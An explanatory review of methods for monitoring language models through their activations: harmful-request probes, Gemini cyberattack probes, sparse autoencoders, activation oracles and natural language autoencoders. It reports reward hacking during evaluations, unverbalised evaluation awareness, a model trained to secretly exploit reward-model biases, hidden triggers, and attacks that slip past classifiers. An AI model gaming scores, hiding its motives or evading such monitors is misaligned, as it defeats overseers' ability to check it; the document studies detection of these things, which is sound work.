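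The probes detected harmful requests in XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts. The safe prompts deliberately include alarming words, such as "kill" in a question about how to kill a Python process. Tsatsos tested each probe on types of prompt absent from its training data, and applied it to the successor models without changing its weights. He also measured the rotation, which is the angle between the difference-of-means directions of the base model and the successor.

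| Base model | AUROC on base | AUROC on distilled | Rotation | AUROC on chat | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 34.9° | 0.872 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 35.1° | 0.925 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 31.2° | 0.926 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 30.5° | 0.938 | 17.1° |

A rotation of 30° sounds large but need not do much harm. If both classes form round clouds of equal spread, a direction that is off by an angle θ keeps a share cos θ of the separation between them, or 87% at 30°. For normally distributed scores whose averages lie d standard deviations apart,

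AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.90 corresponds to d = 1.81. Reducing that by 13% gives 1.57, and the AUROC falls only to 0.87. The probes did even better than this on the distilled models, where they kept 88% to 98% of the separation that a newly fitted probe achieved. Directions for properties unrelated to safety rotated by similar amounts.

The false-alarm rate didn't transfer as well. Tsatsos also tested the probes on OR-Bench, which includes harmless prompts that sound harmful. At the usual cut-off, an estimated probability of 0.5, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of these prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones. A shift that raises all scores equally doesn't change the AUROC, but a researcher who counts flags would see more "harmful" requests after the update even if users had sent the same prompts.

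Cut-offs also failed to transfer between datasets. One that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught 19% to 34% of the toxic ones in OR-Bench. If the actual detection rate is 22% and a researcher assumes 90%, the estimated prevalence will be about a quarter of the true one, with no false positives. Reusing an old probe may save researchers from fitting a new one, but they still need a separate labelled sample for every model version and every source of texts. A comparison of rates between versions also depends on how reliably the probe ranks models.

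Some of what transferred was sensitivity to wording. A classifier given only the text had an AUROC of 0.73 on XSTest, well below the probes. On OR-Bench, it scored 0.64 while the base-model probes scored 0.67 to 0.84, so the probe had little advantage for one of the models. All the successors shared their base model's architecture and vocabulary. Tsatsos notes that in MacDiarmid and colleagues' work on sleeper agents, directions transferred between models with the same base model but not between models with different ones.

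#### Reward hacking during evaluations

Bergen and colleagues kept the model the same and changed the task. Their September 2026 study, *Monitoring and discovering reward hacking with internal representations during LLM evaluations*, concerns reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. According to Tsatsos, they fitted difference-of-means probes on synthetic examples of reward hacking, and the probes transferred to evaluation environments not used to fit them.

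Probes for reward hacking could help correct benchmark results. If a model passes 60 of 100 tasks but gets 15 of those passes by reward hacking, it has solved only 45. A probe only has to rank transcripts well to find the most suspicious ones for a person to read. Estimating how many passes are false also requires knowing the probe's error rates in that environment, since unusual but legitimate solutions might cause many false alarms.

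### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

In a January 2026 study, Kramár and colleagues dealt with several of these problems at once. They built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Nearly all real prompts are harmless, and harmless questions about computer security can look much like harmful ones.

#### The data

The training set had 3,175 examples, almost all of them short, and included only 41 multi-turn attacks. The researchers used separate validation data to choose between probes and set cut-offs, and deliberately made the test data different from both. The ordinary prompts came from one Google product for training and from another for validation and testing. The ordinary validation prompts were unrelated to programming, while the ordinary test prompts were all about it.

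The researchers did not fit their standard probes on very long prompts. They made harmless long prompts by adding whole software repositories to programming requests, and these prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. For long attacks, they placed a harmful request among similar material. They removed 1,711 of the 2,147 attack prompts because these contained requests that matched ones in the training data.

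They set each cut-off to minimise a weighted average of the error rates, with weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. They fitted each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation error. The starting point mattered much less than the design. Choosing the best starting point typically lowered the test error by 0.3 percentage points, while the best design's error was 3.9 points lower than the averaging linear probe's.

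#### Long prompts

The table gives selected test results as percentages. The last column is the weighted error over all test sets, including some not shown here.

| Classifier | Ordinary prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 0.3 | 0.7 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 2.04 |
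| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reading the text | 0.2 | 0.2 | 16.0 | 13.4 | 20.9 | 2.21 |
| Attention probe, also fitted on long prompts | 0.6 | 1.2 | 9.4 | 1.3 | 29.3 | 2.38 |
| Probe from automated search | 0.1 | 1.7 | 9.7 | 4.8 | 32.1 | 2.53 |
| Window probe | 0.7 | 1.2 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 2.64 |
| Attention probe | 0.3 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 3.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reading the text | 0.7 | 0.2 | 11.4 | 55.4 | 27.4 | 3.71 |
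| Linear probe, averaged | 1.1 | 0.5 | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 6.18 |

The ordinary attention probe missed 10% of short attacks but 88% of long ones, because the relevant tokens received too little of the total weight. A new design that took the maximum over tokens missed only 0.4% of long attacks but flagged 7.8% of long harmless prompts. The window probe, which takes the highest weighted average over 10 neighbouring tokens, kept both error rates low, even though the researchers had trained it only on short prompts. The 3.0% appears to be 7 of 231 prompts, so small differences in that column mean little.

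Adding long prompts to the attention probe's training data also solved the problem, but training then took 22 times the computing resources. The activations for prompts of up to a million tokens did not fit in the processors' memory, so the researchers had to keep moving data in and out.

#### Automated search

Kramár and colleagues also searched for designs with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program, building on the versions that score best. The search started from an attention probe and tried about 2,500 designs. The researchers estimate that it removed about half of the removable test error. Early in the search, AlphaEvolve independently found a design that takes the maximum over tokens. The final version used both the highest and the lowest value over the text.

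The search used errors on some long prompts as feedback, so its probe's 4.8% miss rate on long attacks does not purely measure generalisation from short prompts to long ones. Some of the early progress was probably also luck, since a favourable starting point can make a design score well. The final probe performed about as well as the window probe. When the researchers resampled the results from the different starting points, the window probe performed better 51% of the time.

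#### Combining a probe with a language model

Kramár and colleagues describe their best probes as comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. In the table, both language models have a lower weighted error than any probe. With an earlier set of weights, in which a missed attack counted 1 instead of 5, the window probe had a lower weighted error than both models. But under those weights, an attention probe that missed 92% of long attacks tied with Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a single weighted score can hide a near-complete failure on one kind of input.

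The two kinds of classifier work best together. In a cascade, the probe alone decides when its score is very low or very high, and a language model reads only the uncertain cases in between. The average cost per text is

cost of the probe + q × cost of the language model

where q is the share of texts that the language model reads. A cascade of a probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost. The study puts q at 8% in one place and about 3% in another. A cascade can beat the language model because the probe is sometimes right where the language model is wrong, especially when its score is extreme. But the uncertainty ranges of most settings overlapped, and the researchers found the lowest error by plotting test results over a range of cut-offs, which slightly favours the cascade. Determined attackers remain a problem for all the classifiers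 in the study. The findings contributed to the probes that Google now uses in Gemini.

A second check also makes rare events easier to count. Suppose a language model reads the 10,890 flagged conversations from the earlier example, confirms 90% of the true positives and rejects 95% of the false ones. That leaves 810 true positives and about 500 false ones, so 62% of the remaining flags are correct instead of 8%. The combined false-positive rate is now 0.05%. If that rate were really a tenth higher, the corrected estimate would rise from 0.100% to 0.106%, instead of doubling as it did in the earlier example. But the detection rate falls from 90% to 81%, because the second check wrongly rejects 90 of the 900 true positives.

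Better training data can reduce a probe's false alarms before any second check. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) studied probes for hidden instructions in material that an AI agent reads. A standard probe flagged 80% of the harmless counterparts of attack texts. Adding matched harmless examples to the training data and using a different classifier reduced this to 17% in applications that the training data covered. In new applications, with cut-offs set for each one, the improved probe stopped 74% of successful attacks, compared with 87% for the standard probe.

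### When is a language model the better instrument?

Using a language model to label a few thousand texts can cost less than collecting training data for a probe. A language model is also the better choice when the definition of the property may change, because the researcher can edit the instructions instead of labelling new examples and refitting the probe. When the activations are unavailable, or the texts come from people or another model, even a probe requires running a model on every text. A language model may also be better at combining information from a long exchange. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed about half as many multi-turn attacks as the window probe.

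*How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) sorted conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan by purpose, such as work, coursework or personal use. This task suits a language model because a reader can usually judge the purpose from the text. But on 194 hand-labelled conversations, the classifier found 78% of those in which the user was mainly expressing something, and only 35% of the conversations it put in that category belonged there. In a sample with those rates, a simple count would give about 2.2 times the true number (0.78 / 0.35). The study therefore treats its figure for this category as an upper bound.

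A probe is more useful when there are very many texts and the model computes the activations anyway, or when the text doesn't contain the answer, as with the denials of hidden goals that Hollinsworth and colleagues tested. But when the text doesn't contain the answer, people can't label it by reading it either, so researchers have to create models whose goals they know. It is uncertain whether the error rates measured on those models apply to others.

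Neither instrument can measure something it never flags. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a language-model judge that checked AI agents handling transactions reported no defects in one set of conversations. The correction formula can't produce a positive estimate from a flag rate of zero, however many defects there are. Only labelling a random sample of the unflagged conversations can show what the judge missed.

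## What if the researcher does not know what to look for?

A fitted probe predicts only what its labels describe. A probe for lies, for instance, won't show that the activations also contain a prediction of the user's native language. Contrast-consistent search needs no labels, but the researcher still has to choose the questions and the logical rule. An automated search for probe designs changes how a probe reads activations but doesn't change what it predicts. Researchers who hope to find something unexpected use methods that describe the activations first, and they choose a specific question later.

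### Sparse autoencoders

An autoencoder is a network that converts its input into another form and then rebuilds the input from it. In a sparse autoencoder, the other form is a much longer list of numbers, called latents, and nearly all of them are zero for any one token. In the original version, an activation h becomes a list of latents z and then a reconstruction ĥ:

z = ReLU(W_e h + b_e)

ĥ = W_d z + b_d

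Each column of the matrix W_d is a direction in activation space that belongs to one latent, so ĥ is a constant plus a weighted sum of a few directions. Training adjusts both matrices and both constant vectors to minimise the average, over very many tokens, of

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ_i |z_i|

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises active latents. The columns of W_d have a fixed length because otherwise the network could avoid the penalty by making the latents tiny and the columns long. Later versions enforce sparsity in other ways, such as keeping only the k largest latents.

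This objective favours short descriptions, which need not match the concepts the model uses. Suppose a model represents "red" as (1, 0) and "car" as (0, 1), so that a red car gives (1, 1). With λ = 0.1, the loss for the red car is at least 0.195 if each concept has its own latent, but a single latent along the diagonal can reduce it to 0.139. If red cars are common in the training texts, the autoencoder can therefore reduce its loss by giving them their own latent, even if the model always handles colour and object separately.

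A latent has no name when training ends. Researchers usually collect the passages on which it is most active and have a language model describe what they have in common. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that such descriptions can be wrong or too broad. One latent identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". The description "mentions of living rooms" was too broad for another latent, which detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 after translation into French, because it did not respond to the French phrase at all.

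#### The comparison with ordinary probes

If each latent stood for one concept, a probe would need only a few of them, which should help most when examples are scarce or labels unreliable. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no datasets with Gemma-2-9B. They selected the 16 or 128 latents whose averages differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared this probe with five ordinary methods applied directly to the activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network.

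They imagined a researcher who picks the best method for each dataset on validation data, which avoids choosing the winner on the test data. They then measured whether this researcher's test results improved when the autoencoder probes were among the options. When the labels were wrong or the text was of a new kind, the validation data would have been misleading, so they compared one autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression.

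| Condition | Range tested | Effect of autoencoder probes |
|---|---|---|
| Plentiful, balanced data | Up to 1,024 examples | Slightly worse on average |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 examples | No average gain |
| Unequal classes | 5% to 95% positive | No average gain |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the labels flipped | No gain over logistic regression |
| New kinds of text | 8 datasets, for example in another language | Often worse than logistic regression |

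An earlier study had found a small advantage for autoencoder probes. Kantamneni and colleagues could produce a similar apparent advantage by letting the autoencoder probes use more of the text than the ordinary probes. When both used only the last token, the autoencoder probes beat the ordinary ones 2.2% of the time. That figure rose to 19.6% when the autoencoder probes could use each latent's highest value over the whole text. It fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also use the whole text, through an attention probe.

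These results are a strong reason not to use autoencoders for a question that already has labels. They are less informative about discovering unexpected features, since the researchers supplied the question every time. But two findings came from looking at the latents. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts, a latent with an AUROC of 0.82 responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The researchers then noticed that the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space, a confound that any probe on the last token could rely on.

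The other finding was about mislabelled sentences in CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. A latent that seemed to detect bad grammar was active on many sentences labelled grammatical, and most of those sentences were in fact ungrammatical. In a sample of 1,000, the majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels. Some of those votes may be wrong, because native speakers in an earlier check disagreed with only 13%.

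Ordinary logistic regression also led to both discoveries. When Kantamneni and colleagues ran the probe for ChatGPT texts over 2.8 million tokens of general text, it scored punctuation highest. This check takes little effort once a probe has been fitted, and it may reveal a confound that nobody thought to test for. An autoencoder adds a breakdown into many separate latents, whereas the probe has only one direction.

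Even a latent with a clear meaning may not reflect anything the model learned. Kantamneni and colleagues cite work in which sparse autoencoders gave interpretable latents for transformers with random weights, so an untrained copy of the model is as useful a control here as it is for probes.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer written questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained theirs on several kinds of task, including questions about conversations, yes-or-no classification and predicting the text around an activation. More varied training gave consistently better results. In their main example, a model had learned to play Taboo, giving hints about the word "tree" without writing it. The oracle identified both the game and the word.

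The oracle's prompt contains placeholder tokens, and the researcher adds the other model's activations at these positions. In the version that Torrielli and colleagues studied, the oracle's own activation r becomes

r′ = r + s‖r‖ · h / ‖h‖

where h is the activation under study and s is normally 1. The formula uses only the direction of h, so the oracle cannot detect anything that the model encodes in an activation's length.

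A correct answer can still be uninformative. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes text inversion, in which an oracle reconstructs the words near the activation and answers from those. Suppose an oracle reports that a user is a nurse, and the conversation mentions night shifts on a ward. Any reader could have guessed this from the text, so the answer is not evidence of what the model inferred. A simple control is to give the text to an ordinary language model and ask it the same question.

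#### Twenty secret words

The secret-word task avoids text inversion because the word appears nowhere in the text. Torrielli and colleagues used it to find out when an oracle's answer can be trusted, testing 20 models that each hid a different word. They gave the oracle the activations from the last ten tokens of a prompt such as "Hint me" and asked for the word. Without the activations, the oracle's input would be identical for all 20 words, so it could be right at most one time in twenty.

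The researchers measured confidence in several ways, including asking the oracle for a number from 0 to 100. They also sampled 20 answers to the same question and used the share that gave the most common word. In the table's AUROC, correct answers are the positive examples. For the calibration error, the researchers sorted the answers into ten bands by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving more weight to bands with more answers.

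| | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, written freely | 41% | 23% | 22% | 43% |
| Correct, chosen from the 20 words | 65% | 53% | 59% | 55% |
| Stated confidence: AUROC | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Stated confidence: calibration error | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Agreement: AUROC | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Agreement: calibration error | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.13 |

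The oracles' stated confidence is not a useful guide to whether their answers are correct. The Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" almost every time but was right in only 21.7% of cases, which gives a calibration error of 1 − 0.217 = 0.783. The Qwen3.6-27B oracle stated higher confidence on average when it was wrong than when it was right. In one pair of examples, it stated 100% for both a correct and an incorrect answer, while the agreement was 75% for the correct answer and 10% for the incorrect one.

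Agreement among the oracle's answers is a much better guide, though an oracle can also give the same wrong answer every time. The most accurate method was to have the oracle score each of the 20 words and take the one with the best score. This found the secret word in a third to a half of the cases where the oracle's free answer was wrong, so the activations had supplied more information than the free answer showed. But this method needs a list of possible answers, which a researcher with no hypothesis doesn't have.

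For open exploration, the relevant accuracy is therefore the 22% to 43% for free answers, which may be optimistic. For three of the four oracles, Torrielli and colleagues chose the layer that gave the highest accuracy on this task. A researcher looking for an unknown secret could not do this, because they would not know which answers were right. In a separate test, the Qwen3.6-27B oracle's accuracy was 6% with activations from halfway through the model and 41% with activations from three quarters of the way through. Torrielli and colleagues also cite a study of safety tasks in which about half of the free answers were too generic to check.

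### From activation to text and back

An oracle answers the question it receives, and that question may suggest an answer. If a researcher asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian, "yes" is a plausible guess whatever the activation contains. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed the question. Their method, developed at Anthropic, uses two language models. The verbalizer V turns an activation into a description of up to about 500 tokens, and the reconstructor R turns the description back into an activation. Training minimises

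L = E ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

where E is the average over activations and descriptions. They report the reconstruction's R², the share of the activations' variance that it explains.

Both networks start as copies of the model under study. The researchers first trained them on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 listed what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. After this stage, the descriptions were readable and the reconstructions explained 30% to 40% of the variance. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the verbalizer for descriptions that led to better reconstructions, while the reconstructor learned from the same descriptions. The variance explained rose to between 60% and 80%.

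#### Why good reconstruction does not make the text true

Suppose the verbalizer swaps "France" and "Italy" in everything it writes, and the reconstructor swaps them back. If π stands for the swap, then

R(π⁻¹(π(V(h)))) = R(V(h))

The reconstruction is unchanged, although every statement about the two countries is now false. The same holds for any other reversible code. The loss does not rule out such codes, but starting from readable summaries makes them less likely, as does a penalty that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used to keep the verbalizer close to its initial behaviour. In early runs without the summaries, the text sometimes became gibberish while the reconstruction improved.

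They tested for hidden codes by shuffling the points in a description, paraphrasing it or translating it into French before reconstruction. Each change lowered the explained variance only a little, so the information did not depend much on the exact wording. This test would not detect the swap of France and Italy, because a translated description would still name the wrong country.

Even without a code, a description with small errors or omissions can allow accurate reconstruction. If a passage is about a Korean dynasty and the description names the wrong king, the reconstructor may still produce nearly the right activation. Leaving out a property that accounts for 0.1% of the variance lowers the explained fraction by about 0.001, even if the property is important for safety.

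Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the descriptions against the texts they came from. The verbalizer made many false statements, and the rate of false statements stayed roughly the same during training while the reconstruction improved. Statements about a passage's general theme were more reliable than names or quotations. Statements that recurred at neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. On average, deleting a true statement damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual statement was true.

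These checks cover only statements about the text, so the researchers tested some statements about the model's plans by intervention. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme for "grab it", the description of its activation at the line break mentioned "rabbit". The researchers replaced the rabbit words in the description with mouse words, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's activation. With a strong enough edit, the line no longer ended in "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect. These results are evidence that the description captured something the model used, but not that it described a complete plan.

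#### Evaluation awareness and a hidden motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the descriptions to look for evaluation awareness that Opus 4.6 did not put into words. They took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as aware if at least one description indicated awareness. More than 5% of responses counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, including 7 where the model never wrote that it might be in a test.

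The share of responses that count as aware means little by itself, because even rare false alarms can inflate it. If one description in 1,000 were a false alarm, 5% of responses would count as aware by accident, and if one in 100 were, about 40% would. The estimate of this noise comes from real programming conversations, where 2 of 50 counted as aware. With a sample that small, the true rate could be as high as about 14%.

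Comparisons between conditions are better evidence. When the researchers steered the model towards or away from awareness, measured awareness rose or fell as expected on all six evaluations. Rewriting the prompts to be more realistic did not increase it on any of eleven evaluations. The steering test mainly shows that the verbalizer can read a direction the researchers added. The rewriting test is more direct evidence for the claim, but several of the differences could have been due to chance.

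The researchers also compared the method with sparse autoencoders in an audit. They trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented research about biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and then taught it to exploit those biases secretly. The model behaved oddly as a result, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes, and an AI agent had to find out why. Agents with access to the method's descriptions could find the cause without seeing any training data, while a sparse autoencoder did not reliably help.

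The verbalizer in this test started as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights contained the invented research. Some of what it wrote about that research may therefore have come from its weights rather than from the activations. Giving it activations from a model that was not trained on the research would help to distinguish these two sources. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an announcement for general readers, describes the method in its heading as turning "Claude's thoughts into text", which suggests a more literal translation than these tests support.

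The descriptions also take a lot of compute. At about 500 tokens per activation, describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript means generating 5 million tokens, while a linear probe needs one weighted sum per token. The descriptions are therefore better suited to choosing a question than to monitoring or counting.

### Reading the model's own units

The methods above rely on an additional network, whose mistakes are hard to separate from properties of the model. Some researchers instead study representations that the model already has. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee and colleagues (6 July 2026), distinguishes a small set of representations that Claude can report on, control and reason with from a much larger volume of automatic processing, according to the summary in RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a feed of Anthropic's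 research. Neuronpedia, an open-source platform for studying models, offers the accompanying tool, called Jacobian Lens. A Jacobian is a matrix that records how much each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly.

If most processing lies outside the reportable set, a search that relies on words may miss it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the same possibility for their verbalizer and give the example of a hidden trigger that a model responds to but cannot name. A labelled probe does not have this limit, because it needs only examples with and without the trigger. Researchers could measure the gap between the two methods by training a model with a known trigger, confirming that a probe can detect it, and testing whether the verbalizer ever mentions it.

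#### Do most units have one main job?

Researchers look for patterns spread over many numbers partly because some units, or neurons, seem to respond to several unrelated concepts. One well-known unit in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published on 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that researchers had misread such cases. He thinks this unit detects a pointed, V-shaped outline. It also responds to foxes' faces and V-shaped flames, and round shapes have the opposite effect.

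Cammarata makes a similar argument for language models. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B examined "neuron poles", the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activity. It estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. His explanation is that a neuron starts with one pattern and gradually acquires related ones. One neuron, for example, responds to "iy", "diy" and "do it yourself".

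Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 units in GPT-2 XL. In 2023, he and his colleagues at OpenAI had interpreted only 1.7% of that model's 307,200 units. The sample's margin of error is about 4 percentage points, so chance cannot explain the change, but a looser standard for what counts as one meaning could explain part of it.

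Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and worked on both the Othello and the sparse-autoencoder studies, raised this objection, among others. He called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", and thought several of the examples still seemed to have more than one meaning. He also doubts that understanding many units separately would fully explain a model, since a harmless-looking unit could contribute to a harmful plan when it is active together with another. Other reactions were more enthusiastic, and one OpenAI employee thought the work might prove to be a major moment in scientific history. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a hopeful commentary, allows that Cammarata may be wrong, or right about the units but wrong about what follows. Cammarata calls his view a working hypothesis, and a technical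 companion paper is still to come.

The disagreement about loose definitions is partly testable. It is easy to think of a theme that connects "iy" and "do it yourself" after seeing both, so a label should be tested on how well it predicts the unit's activity on new texts. Suppose a unit is active on 1,000 of 100,000 new tokens. A broad label fits 5,000 tokens, including 800 of the active ones. It covers 80% of the active tokens, but the unit is active on only 16% of the tokens that fit the label, so something else must determine when the unit responds. A narrow label might fit 300 tokens, 290 of them active. It is right 97% of the time but covers only 29% of the active tokens. An audit should report both figures and include random texts as well as the texts that activate the unit most strongly.

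Even a convincing label describes only one unit. Deception or evaluation awareness may involve many units, so a researcher who wants to measure either one will probably still need a probe that combines them.

### Explore first, then test on new data

Latents, descriptions and labelled units are all good sources of hypotheses, and a labelled probe is a good way to test one. In practice, the researcher can proceed as follows:

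1. Explore one set of texts with an open method and look for a pattern that recurs across many of them.
2. Write down the hypothesis, including the rule for labelling texts, the layer and token to read, and the scores to expect if the hypothesis is true and if it is false.
3. Collect new texts, label them without looking at the activations, then fit a probe on some and test it on the rest.

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language, shows how much the first step can contribute. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their descriptions mentioned the language of the answer well before the answer began. In one prompt that mentioned vodka, the description referred to Russian before that word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when they changed "vodka" to "champagne", which suggests that the word did not cause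 the switch. They suspected faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language, and they then found such examples in the training data.

A probe could have tested the hypothesis on more than the five transcripts analysed. A researcher would collect new English prompts, some originally written in English and some translated from Russian, and label them by origin. If the hypothesis is right, a probe should be able to tell the two groups apart before the answer starts, and prompts that score high for Russian origin should lead to more Russian answers. A classifier trained only on the text would show how much of the difference any reader could notice.

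The researcher can't confirm the hypothesis with the texts used for exploration, because they chose the hypothesis for fitting those texts. This is the same problem as choosing the best of many layers, but on a much larger scale. If an autoencoder has 16,000 useless latents with independent scores, the best of them will have an AUROC of about 0.66 on average with 100 positive and 100 negative examples. With a million latents, it will be about 0.70. Either score would be highly significant for a latent chosen in advance, but the expected AUROC of this best latent on new examples is 0.5.

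When a computer does the search, a permutation test can correct for picking the best of many candidates by repeating the whole search with shuffled labels. A person who reads 200 descriptions and follows up the most striking one can't repeat the search like this, and usually doesn't know how many other ideas would have seemed equally striking. Testing the idea on new data avoids the problem, because those data had no influence on the choice.

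However, the new texts must not share the pattern that the probe may have relied on. In the collection of human and ChatGPT texts, a random half set aside at the start would have had the same full stops and spaces at the end, so a probe that used only punctuation would have passed the test. After finding the latent for punctuation, the researcher should give all the new texts the same ending and check how much of the probe's AUROC remains.
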